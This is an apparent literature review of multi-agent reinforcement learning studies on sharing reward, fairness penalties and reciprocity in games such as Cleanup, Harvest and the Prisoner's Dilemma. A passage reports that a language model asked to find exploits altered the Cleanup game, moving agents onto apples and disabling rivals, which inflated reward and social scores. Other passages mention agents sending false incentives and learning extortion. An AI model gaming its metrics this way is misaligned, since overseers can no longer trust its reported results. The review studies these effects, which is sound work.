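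Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points shared among all five agents, or 0.4 each. Blue mushrooms give 3 points to the other agents only, and orange ones destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later when the others eat the extra green ones. Selfish agents learned this when they started alone and met the others one at a time. Agents that trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red because they failed to learn which behaviour earned the most reward, not because red was the best selfish choice. With the one-at-a-time training, reward exchange had no conflict to remove, and it slightly lowered the total reward.

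In Clean Up, exchanging rewards also changed which agents cleaned the river. In a recording from before the exchange, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only after the apples had stopped growing. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and harvested nothing, so its only reward was its share of the others' apples. If the other six agents collect 4,600 apples in total, in equal amounts, and every agent keeps 25% of its own reward, the cleaner receives 575 points and each harvester about 671.

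### When agents choose their own payments

All these schemes fix the rate in advance. Letting agents decide how much to give would require less central control, but the transfers may not lead to mutual cooperation. Suppose A alone commits to giving B 30% of its reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A still does best by defecting, whatever B does. When A defects, B now gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting, so B cooperates and A ends up with 3.5. According to *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that one-sided commitments to transfer reward can't bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers have therefore had players accept a contract before it takes effect.

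In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus (2024) found that self-interested users gain by having their learning agents pay others, and that in a broad class of games everyone is better off. In auctions, however, the payments led bidders to collude and left the auctioneer with little or no revenue.

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) measures exploitation in agents that accept payments from others. An agent is exploited if it earns less in total, payments included, than it would have earned by training on its own reward without payments, and the difference is the amount of exploitation. The paper applies this measure to the method from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, in which each agent learns to pay others to influence their training.

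Chelărescu's main test was a two-player game called Escape Room. Each agent can stay at the start, go to a lever or go to a door. The door opens only while the other agent is at the lever, and an agent loses a point for moving unless it gets through the door. He reduced the prize for escaping from 10 points to 1.1. When the agents could not give each other reward, both learned to stay where they were and earned 0. When they could, one agent learned to go through the door and keep the whole prize. The other kept going to the lever after its partner had stopped giving it reward, and so did worse than if it had never accepted any.

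Paying helps the payer only while it changes the other agent's behaviour. Once the recipient has learned to pull the lever, the payer's own training favours smaller payments. If the recipient keeps pulling the lever as the payments shrink, they can fall to nothing.

Chelărescu then let agents refuse payments. The sender still lost whatever it had offered, but a refused payment did not affect the recipient's training. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying at the start.

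The reduced prize made the problem unusually hard because it left only a narrow range of fair reward transfers. The agent at the lever loses 1 point, so it must receive at least that much, and the agent at the door is worse off if it gives more than 1.1. The original prize would make this range much wider, but agents trained without transfers did badly in that version. Both rushed to the door and lost a point each. An agent that received nothing for working the lever would therefore do no worse than it had done independently, and the measure would show no exploitation. Whether an agent counts as exploited depends partly on how well the agents used for comparison have learned.

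In a two-agent game of Cleanup, the harvester made payments to the cleaner and ended with about −60 points, while the cleaner earned about 100. Independent agents earned 5 each. When the harvester reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cooperating. Refusing payments would not have helped the harvester, because it was spending more than it earned. These small experiments from a master's thesis show that both kinds of loss can occur, but they give little evidence of how common they are.

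Agents could also abuse reward exchange deliberately. *PIMbot* (2023) describes how an adversarial agent can steer others with false incentive rewards if the recipients cannot check them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* left open how to prevent this.

### Whether a fixed exchange prevents exploitation

A fixed, equal exchange prevents some of these outcomes. An agent cannot attract a partner by transferring reward and then stop, and it cannot give away more than it earns, because it transfers only a share of its earnings. In Chelărescu's Cleanup game, transfers do not change the two agents' combined reward, so together they earned about 40 points from the game. If they had behaved the same way and the harvester had collected all 40 points, transferring half would have left each agent with 20.

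It can still fail when agents do different jobs. In Escape Room with a prize of 1.1, suppose one agent goes to the lever, the other goes to the door, and each hands over a share w of its gains and losses. The rewards are then

lever: 2.1w − 1
door: 1.1 − 2.1w

At w = 0.5 both agents get 0.05, slightly more than the 0 they would get by staying at the start. At w = 0.4 the agent at the door gets 0.26 and the one at the lever gets −0.16. The agent at the lever still has no reason to leave. If it stayed at the start while its partner went to the closed door, the partner would lose a point and pass on 0.4 of that loss, so the agent would get −0.4. A rate high enough to keep an agent cooperating can therefore be too low to compensate it for what it loses by cooperating. By Chelărescu's measure this agent is exploited, although it loses much less than the one point it would lose without exchange.

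The exchange also does not guarantee cooperation here. Even at w = 0.5, an agent that goes to the lever while its partner stays at the start loses half a point, so both agents staying at the start remains an equilibrium.

An agent that does well alone can also lose by sharing. If it earns 10 points independently and its partner earns nothing and can't help, an equal split leaves it with 5. Economists call a scheme individually rational if no participant would be better off staying out. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) includes this condition among the aims of a good payment scheme. A designer can use the self-interest level to determine whether an agent should cooperate once the exchange is in force, but not whether the agent should join.

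Willis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's expectations can make joining the agreement irrational. In the game of Chicken, an agent that is sure its partner will give way expects 4 points from defecting and would get 3 under the agreement. Their proposal also requires a currency that all agents value equally and some way to bind agents to the agreement, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the payments automatically.

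A designer can impose the exchange without agreement, but this requires a lot of central control. Someone has to choose the rate, and a central program has to read and redistribute every agent's reward. Finding the rate can also take a lot of computation. In the 2025 experiments, testing nine rates over five runs took about 810 million game steps for each environment, not counting the selfish training beforehand.

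Separately owned agents may not reveal their rewards, and they may have a reason to lie if payments depend on what they report. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that can see what others do but not what they earn. Each agent estimates the others' results by applying its own reward function to them, which works in some settings and fails in others. These estimates could replace a central record of rewards when an agent only needs to take others into account, but someone must still carry out any transfer of reward between agents.

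Agents could also negotiate the terms themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language model agents draft contracts in anything from ordinary prose to formal notation, so that an outside authority can see and enforce what they agreed. In its bargaining tests, the agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal.

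## Group reward and fairness in the Cleanup game

A group of agents that train on the whole group's reward can do well at Cleanup even when some of them earn nothing. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reported this in an appendix to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their five agents trained on its own reward plus η times the sum of the other four agents' rewards. The researchers tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both Cleanup and Harvest. At that value, an agent's own reward has about 23% of the total weight, close to the 20% it would have if all five rewards counted equally.

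These groups earned more in total than selfish ones. But in every setting the researchers tried, each group that scored more than 20 points in Cleanup had at least one member without a positive score, and some agents never received any reward.

The score here is an agent's individual reward, before any sharing. An agent that only cleans still trains on a shared reward that includes the apples others pick, so training doesn't push it to change its behavior. Unequal scores harm nobody in a simulation, but they would matter if the individual rewards stood for something people need, such as the income of each agent's owner.

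### Why a sum permits neglect

Suppose three agents can finish an episode with individual rewards of (12, 0, 0) or (4, 4, 4). Both add up to 12, so under full sharing every agent trains on a reward of 4 either way. Training therefore doesn't move the agents from one outcome to the other, and which one the group reaches depends on what they happen to learn first.

The sum often favours the unequal outcome. In Cleanup, the river and the orchard are apart, so an agent that does both jobs loses time walking between them. If specialising raises the total to 13, (13, 0, 0) has a higher sum than (4, 4, 4). In Harvest, an agent that collects nothing leaves more apples to regrow. Jaques and colleagues found that the group's total was very high when one agent failed to learn to pick apples at all. They called this a spurious solution and left such runs out of their Harvest results.

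They also compared groups by multiplying the total by a measure of equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2N × total reward)

Here R_i is agent i's reward for the episode and N is the number of agents. For (12, 0, 0), the differences add up to 48, counting each pair in both directions, and 2N times the total reward is 72, so E is 1/3. The table adds two outcomes, one where everyone does at least as well as in (4, 4, 4) and one where everyone does worse.

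| Measure | (12, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4) | (6, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Equality | 0.33 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Total × equality | 4 | 12 | 12.7 | 9 |
| Product of rewards | 0 | 64 | 96 | 27 |

Equality alone is a poor objective because it ranks (3, 3, 3) above (6, 4, 4), even though every agent is worse off in the first case. Raising equality by taking from those who have more, without giving to anyone else, is called levelling down. Agents trained only on equality could get a perfect score by wasting apples until they all had equally few.

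Multiplying equality by the total avoids this. With three agents, an extra point for the richest agent still raises the product by a third of a point, and an extra point for the poorest raises it by five thirds. Jaques and colleagues used this measure only to compare groups after training, so their experiments don't show what agents would learn if it were their reward.

### Penalties for envy and guilt

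Hughes and colleagues put a dislike of inequality into each agent's own reward. They adapted a model of human behaviour that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999:

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when others have less. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

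With those values, the outcome (12, 0, 0) gives the first agent 11.4, because the guilt penalty subtracts 0.6. The other two agents each get −30, entirely from the envy penalty. At (4, 4, 4), both penalties are zero and each agent gets 4.

The formula has to change to work in a game with many steps, because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment. An agent that eats an apple now isn't really ahead of a neighbour that ate one just before. Hughes and colleagues therefore had agents compare running records of recent reward. At each step, an agent's record shrinks by a fixed proportion, then grows by any new reward. Every agent can see all the records.

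The running record may explain how a guilt weight of only 0.05 can change behaviour, because an agent is penalised at every step while it stays ahead. If records fade by 4% a step, for example, one apple can add as much as 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 points to the total guilt penalty of an agent that is ahead of everyone, which is more than the reward for the apple.

According to figures that Jaques and colleagues collected, selfish groups earned a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup, while inequity-averse groups earned 275. In Harvest, selfish groups earned 485 and inequity-averse groups earned 750. Guilt and envy did not help equally in the two games.

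| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large gain when all five agents have it | Small gain |
| **Envy** | No gain | Large gain, even if only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, an agent with a guilt penalty incurs it by harvesting while others clean, because it gets more reward than they do. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, which lets the others catch up. This works only if some agents are already cleaning, because when all five wait in the orchard, none is ahead and none is penalized. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues derive a guilt penalty that grows with the number of cooperators. They argue that guilt can solve a dilemma if early learning produces several cooperators by itself, which they say happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Guilt is also a noisier signal in Harvest, where an agent's lead depends on how the apples around it happen to be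 arranged.

Agents with guilt are easy to exploit, because a selfish agent can stay in the orchard without penalty while they clean. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it.

Some of the penalties' benefit probably comes from better credit assignment, which has little to do with fairness. Learners find it hard to connect overharvesting with a shortage many steps later, whereas a penalty for being ahead arrives almost at once and serves as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest.

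### Why fines work in Harvest but not in Cleanup

Envy gives agents a reason to use the fining beam, which again takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target. A selfish agent gains nothing directly by firing it. If the individual rewards are (6, 4, 4) and the second agent has an envy weight of 5 and no guilt, its reward after the envy penalty is 4 − (5/2) × 2 = −1. If it fines the first agent, the individual rewards become (−44, 3, 4) and its reward after the envy penalty rises to 0.5.

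In Harvest, fining an agent when and where it takes too many apples can teach it the behaviour the group needs, because an agent that learns to keep away from the punisher also leaves the apples there alone. One envious agent can protect the harvest this way. In Cleanup, keeping away from the punisher doesn't get any cleaning done. Punishment may push free-riders to try something else, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

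The design is egalitarian if all five agents have the envy term, because they then have equal roles. If only one agent has it, that agent in practice enforces cooperation by fining the others, even though it was never instructed to. This is close to the teacher role that an egalitarian design excludes.

The fines greatly reduce the group's reward. In the example above, one shot cut the total from 14 to −37. Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient, because the group lost so much of its reward to fines. The agents did much better when measured by apples eaten than by score.

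Envy also creates a motive for levelling down. The envious agent in (6, 4, 4) gets −1 after the penalty, but it would get 0 if someone destroyed the whole harvest and left all three agents with nothing.

Hughes and colleagues observed levelling down in a small test. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent had a button that removed any apples the richer one had not yet collected. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious agents did, even though they gained no apples. In two related games, guilty agents pressed a button that gave extra apples to a poorer partner and one that sent away their own apples.

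These rewards all require agents to see each other's rewards. Jaques and colleagues avoided that by rewarding agents for influencing what others did. Their best versions scored 392 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest. But this makes influencing others a goal for every agent, so it suits an egalitarian design less well than a penalty for inequality does.

### Proportional fairness

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* takes the logarithm of each agent's expected reward before adding the rewards together. Agent i tries to maximise

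J_i = log V_i + η Σ log V_j

where V_i is the total discounted reward that agent i can expect, the sum covers the other agents, and η is the weight on them. At η = 1, all agents have the same objective. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the rewards, so this objective prefers (4, 4, 4), with a product of 64, to (12, 0, 0), with a product of 0. Engineers first used the idea, called proportional fairness, to share out capacity in telecommunications networks.

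An extra point counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 2 points as for one that expects 20. The objective still rises whenever any agent gains, so lowering better-off agents' rewards just to make rewards more equal can't improve it.

Maximizing the product of the agents' rewards can sacrifice a lot of total reward to help the worst-off agent. Rewards of (12, 12, 3) have a product of 432, more than the 400 of (20, 20, 1), but the total falls from 41 to 27. If agents report their own earnings, they have a reason to understate them, because the group reward gives more weight to an agent that looks poor.

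The paper derives how large η must be for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium in a two-player dilemma. With temptation T, reward R and sucker's payoff S, and T greater than R, the condition is

η ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

Every payoff must be positive to have a logarithm. Adding 1 to the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs gives T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, where P is the payoff for mutual defection. The condition is then η ≥ log(1.5)/log(4), or about 0.29. Without logarithms, an agent would need η ≥ (6 − 4)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. This matches the 40% exchange rate for the same dilemma, since an agent that gives away 40% of its reward weights its partner's reward at two thirds of its own.

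The lower number is less impressive than it looks, because it applies only when the partner cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is the better choice only if

η ≥ (log P − log S) / (log T − log P)

which is about 0.63 here. Between 0.29 and 0.63 the game has become a Stag Hunt, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria. Making cooperation the best choice against every partner takes almost as much weight on the other agent as it does without logarithms. An agent that cooperates with a defector drops from 2 points to 1, and on a logarithmic scale halving a small reward is as bad as halving a large one.

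The threshold also depends on the payoff baseline. Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change a selfish player's choices, but adding 10 instead of 1 raises the threshold for an equilibrium from 0.29 to about 0.55. A designer could therefore make the same dilemma look easy or hard to solve by choosing a different baseline.

The experiments used Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own network, and episodes of 100 steps. At η = 1, the proportionally fair group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. A group that trained on the plain sum levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. (If two agents in seven split everything equally, the coefficient is 0.71. If one takes it all, the figure is 0.86.)

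The fairer objective also tripled the harvest. The paper attributes this partly to the credit assignment problem that arises when agents' rewards are simply summed. The new training rule divides each agent's contribution by that agent's expected reward, which shrinks the signal from other agents that already earn high rewards. It also gives an agent that has learned to harvest little or nothing a strong incentive to start.

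The group with η = 0.7 collected the most apples, while the group with η = 1 collected the fewest and distributed them least equally. At η = 0.2, agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning, and the harvest fell. All these groups had Gini coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2.

The comparison with the plain sum was probably too favourable to the new objective. It used only full sharing (η = 1), although Jaques and colleagues found that summed rewards can also work better with less sharing. Training lasted 300,000 steps, whereas Willis and colleagues trained their Clean Up agents for 18 million at each stage, so the group with the plain sum might have improved with more time. The paper acknowledges that apples grew back so fast that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, and it offers no proof that learning settles at an equilibrium. A second version, which used a less stable training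 algorithm, gave results too noisy to interpret with confidence.

### When fairness costs performance

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, studied a task where equal treatment can hinder the team. Three pursuers chase an evader. A capture earns 50 points, every other step subtracts 0.1, and all three train on the team's total. The evader always moves at speed 1.0, and the researchers varied the pursuers' speed as a measure of skill. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but at speed 1.0 or below, chasing it directly no longer works.

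The pursuers needed a shared reward to work as a team. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did badly once they had lost their speed advantage, while those with a shared reward still performed well at half the evader's speed. But they did so by dividing into roles, with two pursuers driving the evader towards a third, which made most of the captures even though nobody had assigned it that role.

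To prevent this, Grupen and colleagues gave all three pursuers identical policies, so that swapping two agents' positions also swaps their actions. They proved that if the agents have equal abilities and equally likely starting positions, an agent's reward is independent of its identity. The pursuers shared captures much more evenly, but their success rate fell steeply at speeds below 0.9, because identical policies stopped the team from using fixed roles.

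A less strict version lets each pursuer keep its own policy and adds a penalty for acting differently from its teammates. With this penalty, fairness reduced captures little or not at all at pursuer speeds of 0.8 and above. Below 0.8, strong penalties quickly reduced the number of captures, while moderate penalties maintained performance down to about 0.7 with slightly less fairness. The effect of fairness on performance therefore depended on the pursuers' skill, because fast pursuers had several good ways to catch the evader, some of them fair, but slow ones needed a designated capturer.

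A team that never catches anything still scores well on the fairness measure, because all its members fail equally. Below speed 0.9, even the ordinary pursuers began to look fair for this reason. A simple program that sent every pursuer straight at the evader was also very fair and caught little.

The measure also allows inequality within an episode if it evens out across episodes. Three agents that take turns getting 12 while the others get 0 would satisfy it, because each expects 4. Proportional fairness also allows this, because it takes the logarithm of expected reward. Inequity-averse agents would incur penalties within each episode, because they compare agents' recent rewards. Taking turns may be a reasonable way to share a job that only one agent can do at a time, but it doesn't help an agent that needs some reward every episode.

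Fairness raised the total reward in Cleanup but lowered it in the hardest pursuit games. The Cleanup agents with a summed reward were far from their best possible total, and five of them weren't harvesting at all, so a rule that got idle agents working could improve both the total and equality. The slow pursuers, however, needed unequal roles to catch anything. Fairness might also lower the total in Cleanup if the agents became so skilled that their main remaining loss was the time spent walking between the river and the orchard.

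### Equality as feedback to a language model

Giving a model information about fairness can also improve performance, even when fairness isn't part of the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes a Python program that controls all ten agents in Cleanup, then revises it three times, each time after receiving the results of the latest version. The model receives either the average reward per agent alone or that average plus four social measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents are still collecting reward) and peace (how many agents are not temporarily removed by a penalty beam). In both conditions, it is instructed to maximise reward per agent.

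| Model | Feedback | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |

The extra feedback raised total reward by 20% with Claude and 54% with Gemini, and it raised equality too. (Equality can fall below zero here because cleaning costs a point each time, which leaves some agents with negative rewards.)

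According to the paper, the average reward alone can't show the model whether to add or remove cleaners. Pollution stops the apples from growing if there are too few cleaners, and the group wastes reward on cleaning if there are too many, so both mistakes can produce the same average. The social measures separate the two cases. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the cleaners lose reward as others harvest. In Gathering, an apple game with no cleaning, reward alone was enough to guide the model, and the extra feedback made almost no difference for Gemini (4.59 against 4.58).

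One program that Gemini or Claude wrote from reward alone allowed only four of the ten agents ever to clean, each starting at its own fixed level of pollution. Another, written from the richer feedback, sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. In both cases all ten agents ran the same code, but the code could look up an agent's number and give it a different job. Unlike the pursuers' identical policies, identical code therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

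The improvement cannot be confidently attributed to equality feedback, because the model received all four measures together and no test removed one at a time. Efficiency is the average reward on a different scale, so the useful information must have come from the other three measures, but sustainability could have contributed as much as equality. Each condition had only three independent runs, and Gemini's results overlapped, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that learn separately, because one model wrote the rules for all ten agents and had no incentive to favor any of them.

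The social measures can be gamed as well. When the researcher asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for exploits, it wrote programs that altered the game, for instance by moving an agent straight onto apples, disabling its rivals or clearing the waste without cleaning. These attacks multiplied reward by up to 59 and also improved the social scores. The ordinary experiments showed no sign of such cheating, but a high equality score would not have ruled it out.

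## Training with random stakes in each other's reward

With reward mixing and inequity penalties, how much each agent's reward depends on the others' results usually stays fixed throughout training. If all the agents learn to cooperate, none of them practices with a partner that defects. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argued that there was no guarantee how such agents would behave with an uncooperative program or person. Baker's method, RUSP, gives agents new random stakes in each other's results in every episode and shows them only a noisy version of those stakes.

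### A new matrix for every episode

The stakes form a matrix. Each row gives the weights used to combine all the agents' individual rewards into one agent's training reward. For three agents, the matrix might look like this.

| | Weight on A's reward | Weight on B's reward | Weight on C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A trains on** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **B trains on** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **C trains on** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

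If A earns 4 points, B loses 2 and C earns 1, A's training reward is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = 1.6

B trains on 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.2, and C on the 1 point it earned.

To produce the matrix, the method first picks a random set of group sizes from the possible ones and splits the agents accordingly. Three agents can form one group of three, a pair plus a group of one, or three groups of one. The method then draws a number between 0 and 1 for each weight inside a group and scales every row to add up to 1. For example, A's weights could have come from draws of 0.9 and 0.6. Weights between groups are zero, so an agent in a group of one is purely selfish. All agents are purely selfish in about a third of three-agent episodes and half of two-agent ones.

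Every agent sees the whole matrix, including its own row, with a random error added to each weight. The typical size of the error is also random, between zero and a maximum, σ_max, and varies by agent and by weight. Agents see this typical size. A may therefore know B's stake in A's results precisely while B knows it only roughly.

After training, Baker removed the sharing and the noise. Each agent then played the original game for its own reward alone, and the agents' observations included this information. RUSP is an egalitarian design because a fixed random procedure sets the stakes and every agent has the same role.

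### Why uncertainty favours returning behaviour in kind

In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 0. A lone defector gets 4 and its victim loses 2. Cooperating therefore costs an agent 2 points and brings its partner 4, whatever the partner does. If s is the agent's weight on its partner's reward, cooperating changes its training reward for the round by

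4s − 2(1 − s) = 6s − 2

which is positive only if s is above 1/3.

In an extreme case, B sees the matrix perfectly and considers only the current round. A can't see the matrix at all, but it can watch B before moving.

1. With nothing to go on, A expects s to be 1/4, because half of the episodes have no sharing and s averages 1/2 in the rest. Cooperating would cost A half a point.
2. B cooperates only if its own weight on A's reward is above 1/3. This holds in three quarters of the episodes with sharing and in none of the others.
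3. If B cooperates, the two must be sharing rewards. A's expected s rises to 1/2, and cooperating gains it 1 point.
4. If B defects, the probability of sharing falls from 1/2 to 1/5. A's expected s is then 0.1, and cooperating would lose it 1.4 points.

A does best by copying B. Once A copies B, even a selfish B has a reason to cooperate if the game is likely to continue. Baker's games lasted ten rounds on average, so B would earn about 20 points by always cooperating. If B always defected, it would earn 4 points in the first round, provided A started by cooperating, and nothing afterwards.

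Baker hypothesized, more loosely, that an agent that can't tell whether another agent is a friend or foe has to react to how cooperative the other is, much as workers who don't know the task have to follow the one who does. Real training is messier than the example because both agents learn at once and both have some information. As Baker notes, Kreps and other economists showed in 1982 that uncertainty about a partner's payoffs or strategy can support cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

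The argument depends on the two agents having different information. If both saw the same noisy matrix, A would learn nothing new about it from B's move. Baker trained agents under that condition, and they learned to always defect. In another variant, each agent saw the matrix with different errors, but both were equally uncertain. Those agents cooperated, but they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

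### Reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Baker trained ten runs in each condition and tested the agents in games of exactly ten rounds. Selfish learners converged on defecting in every round. RUSP agents learned to cooperate, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher.

An agent that cooperates with copies of itself might cooperate with everyone, so Baker also paired agents with a fixed program that always defected and another that always cooperated. RUSP agents defected more against the defector than against the cooperator. This difference was unstable when agents could see the stakes exactly, but became much more stable when one agent in ten played an old version of its policy during training.

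Reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards almost equally and could see the matrix without noise. In that case an agent can tell from the matrix whom to help, so it has little reason to watch what anyone does. Baker used a lenient standard in this comparison, counting a policy as reciprocal if it defected even one more time in ten rounds against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

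Reciprocity can also depend on what an agent has seen a partner do to others. In a three-player game, two agents at a time played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watched. Baker had a trained agent only watch until the last round, when it played against a fixed program. RUSP agents usually treated the program as they had seen it treat others, while selfish agents and agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this.

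In a harder test, an agent had to remember one partner's good conduct while a constant defector was also in the game. In some runs, RUSP agents cooperated with the cooperative partner up to 60% more often than with the defector, but only when training made heavy use of old policies. Baker later reported, without giving figures, that reputation emerged much more stably if some stakes were negative, so that an agent could gain from another's loss.

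### Teams that leave an agent out

Prisoner's Buddy has five players. In each round, an agent chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If a choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 points and the agent it chose gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned 0. RUSP agents paired up, and many pairs lasted nearly the whole episode, which had about ten rewarded rounds. Baker presents this as resistance to betrayal, because an agent that switches to a new partner can get 2 points from the new pair and 1 from the old partner's unreturned choice. If rewards add up this way, though, the agent would also get 3 points by staying with its old partner while the newcomer chose it. The incentive to betray is therefore weaker than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With an odd number of agents, at least one is always without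 a partner.

Oasis is designed to leave one agent out. Three agents with simulated bodies compete for one source of food. Each gains 1 point for every step it survives and loses 100 when it dies. Each also loses 1 unit of health per step, and the food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units in total, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can attack each other, and one that dies stays out of play for 100 steps.

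RUSP agents died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. With σ_max at 1, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had teamed up and kept it from the food. The average reward doesn't show this imbalance. The pair's teamwork was also imperfect, since the pair did better when Baker fixed the teams in advance. Learning also took a long time, with every thousand training iterations using about 3.8 million episodes.

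### Harvest and Cleanup without uncertainty

In Harvest and Cleanup, RUSP agents reached collective rewards that Baker judged competitive with those of earlier methods, though the training algorithms differed, which ruled out a direct comparison. Random stakes were enough here even when the agents could see them exactly, so the noise was unimportant.

One possible reason is that agents in these games have to learn how to cooperate as well as choose to. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate at any time, but in Cleanup it has to discover that cleaning a distant river makes apples grow. Episodes with shared rewards give it a reason to learn this, and it may keep cooperating when the sharing stops. Baker reports only the group's total for the two games and did not test the agents against fixed cooperators and defectors, so the results don't show whether agents reciprocated in these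 games or how evenly they shared the work.

### Lasting differences in concern for others

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a permanent attitude to the others. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide resources between self and others, and expressed it as an angle:

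θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent trains on its own reward minus a penalty for missing a target angle, which represents how the others' average reward compares with its own. The angle is 45° when the two are equal. With a target of 75°, the penalty disappears when the others earn on average 3.7 times as much as the agent. With a target of 90°, it disappears when the agent earns nothing and the others earn something.

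McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five at a time playing Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target, which was 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the total reward, with equality in brackets (1 means equal rewards).

| Population | Average target | Harvest | Cleanup |
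|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The uniform altruists had the highest total reward in Harvest, but their individual rewards were very unequal. Even when every agent aims to leave the reward to the others, some agent has to collect the apples. Most agents worked for the group, and a few specialised in taking what the others produced. Median reward was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, averaging 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

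It is hard to say how much of this came from diversity, and a moderate target may have helped more. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at that angle. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, total rewards were close and the mixed groups were slightly less equal. Among mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median reward in Harvest when the average target was high, but the effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

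Concern for others also put agents at a disadvantage. In the two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more, spared the last apple in a patch more often, and left for the river while apples were still in view. They tended to earn less than the other agents.

### What varied partners can teach

A selfish agent that meets such a mixture of partners might learn to treat them differently. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this by freezing agents with different orientations and training a new selfish agent against them. In a Stag Hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, where the worst result comes when neither player gives way, it learned to defect against cooperators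 and cooperate with defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against everyone, and lost nothing by doing so because the frozen partners didn't respond to its behavior.

Partners that respond to an agent's behaviour can change this result without any change to the rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on their own reward in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs whose chance of cooperating depended on the previous round, with the probabilities drawn at random. Agents had to work out from play which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other, but defected if the researchers told them which kind of partner they faced or removed the simple programs.

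Weis and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for their own results learned to reciprocate through attempts to exploit each other. First, an agent trained with varied partners learned to adapt within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, then learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened this shift.

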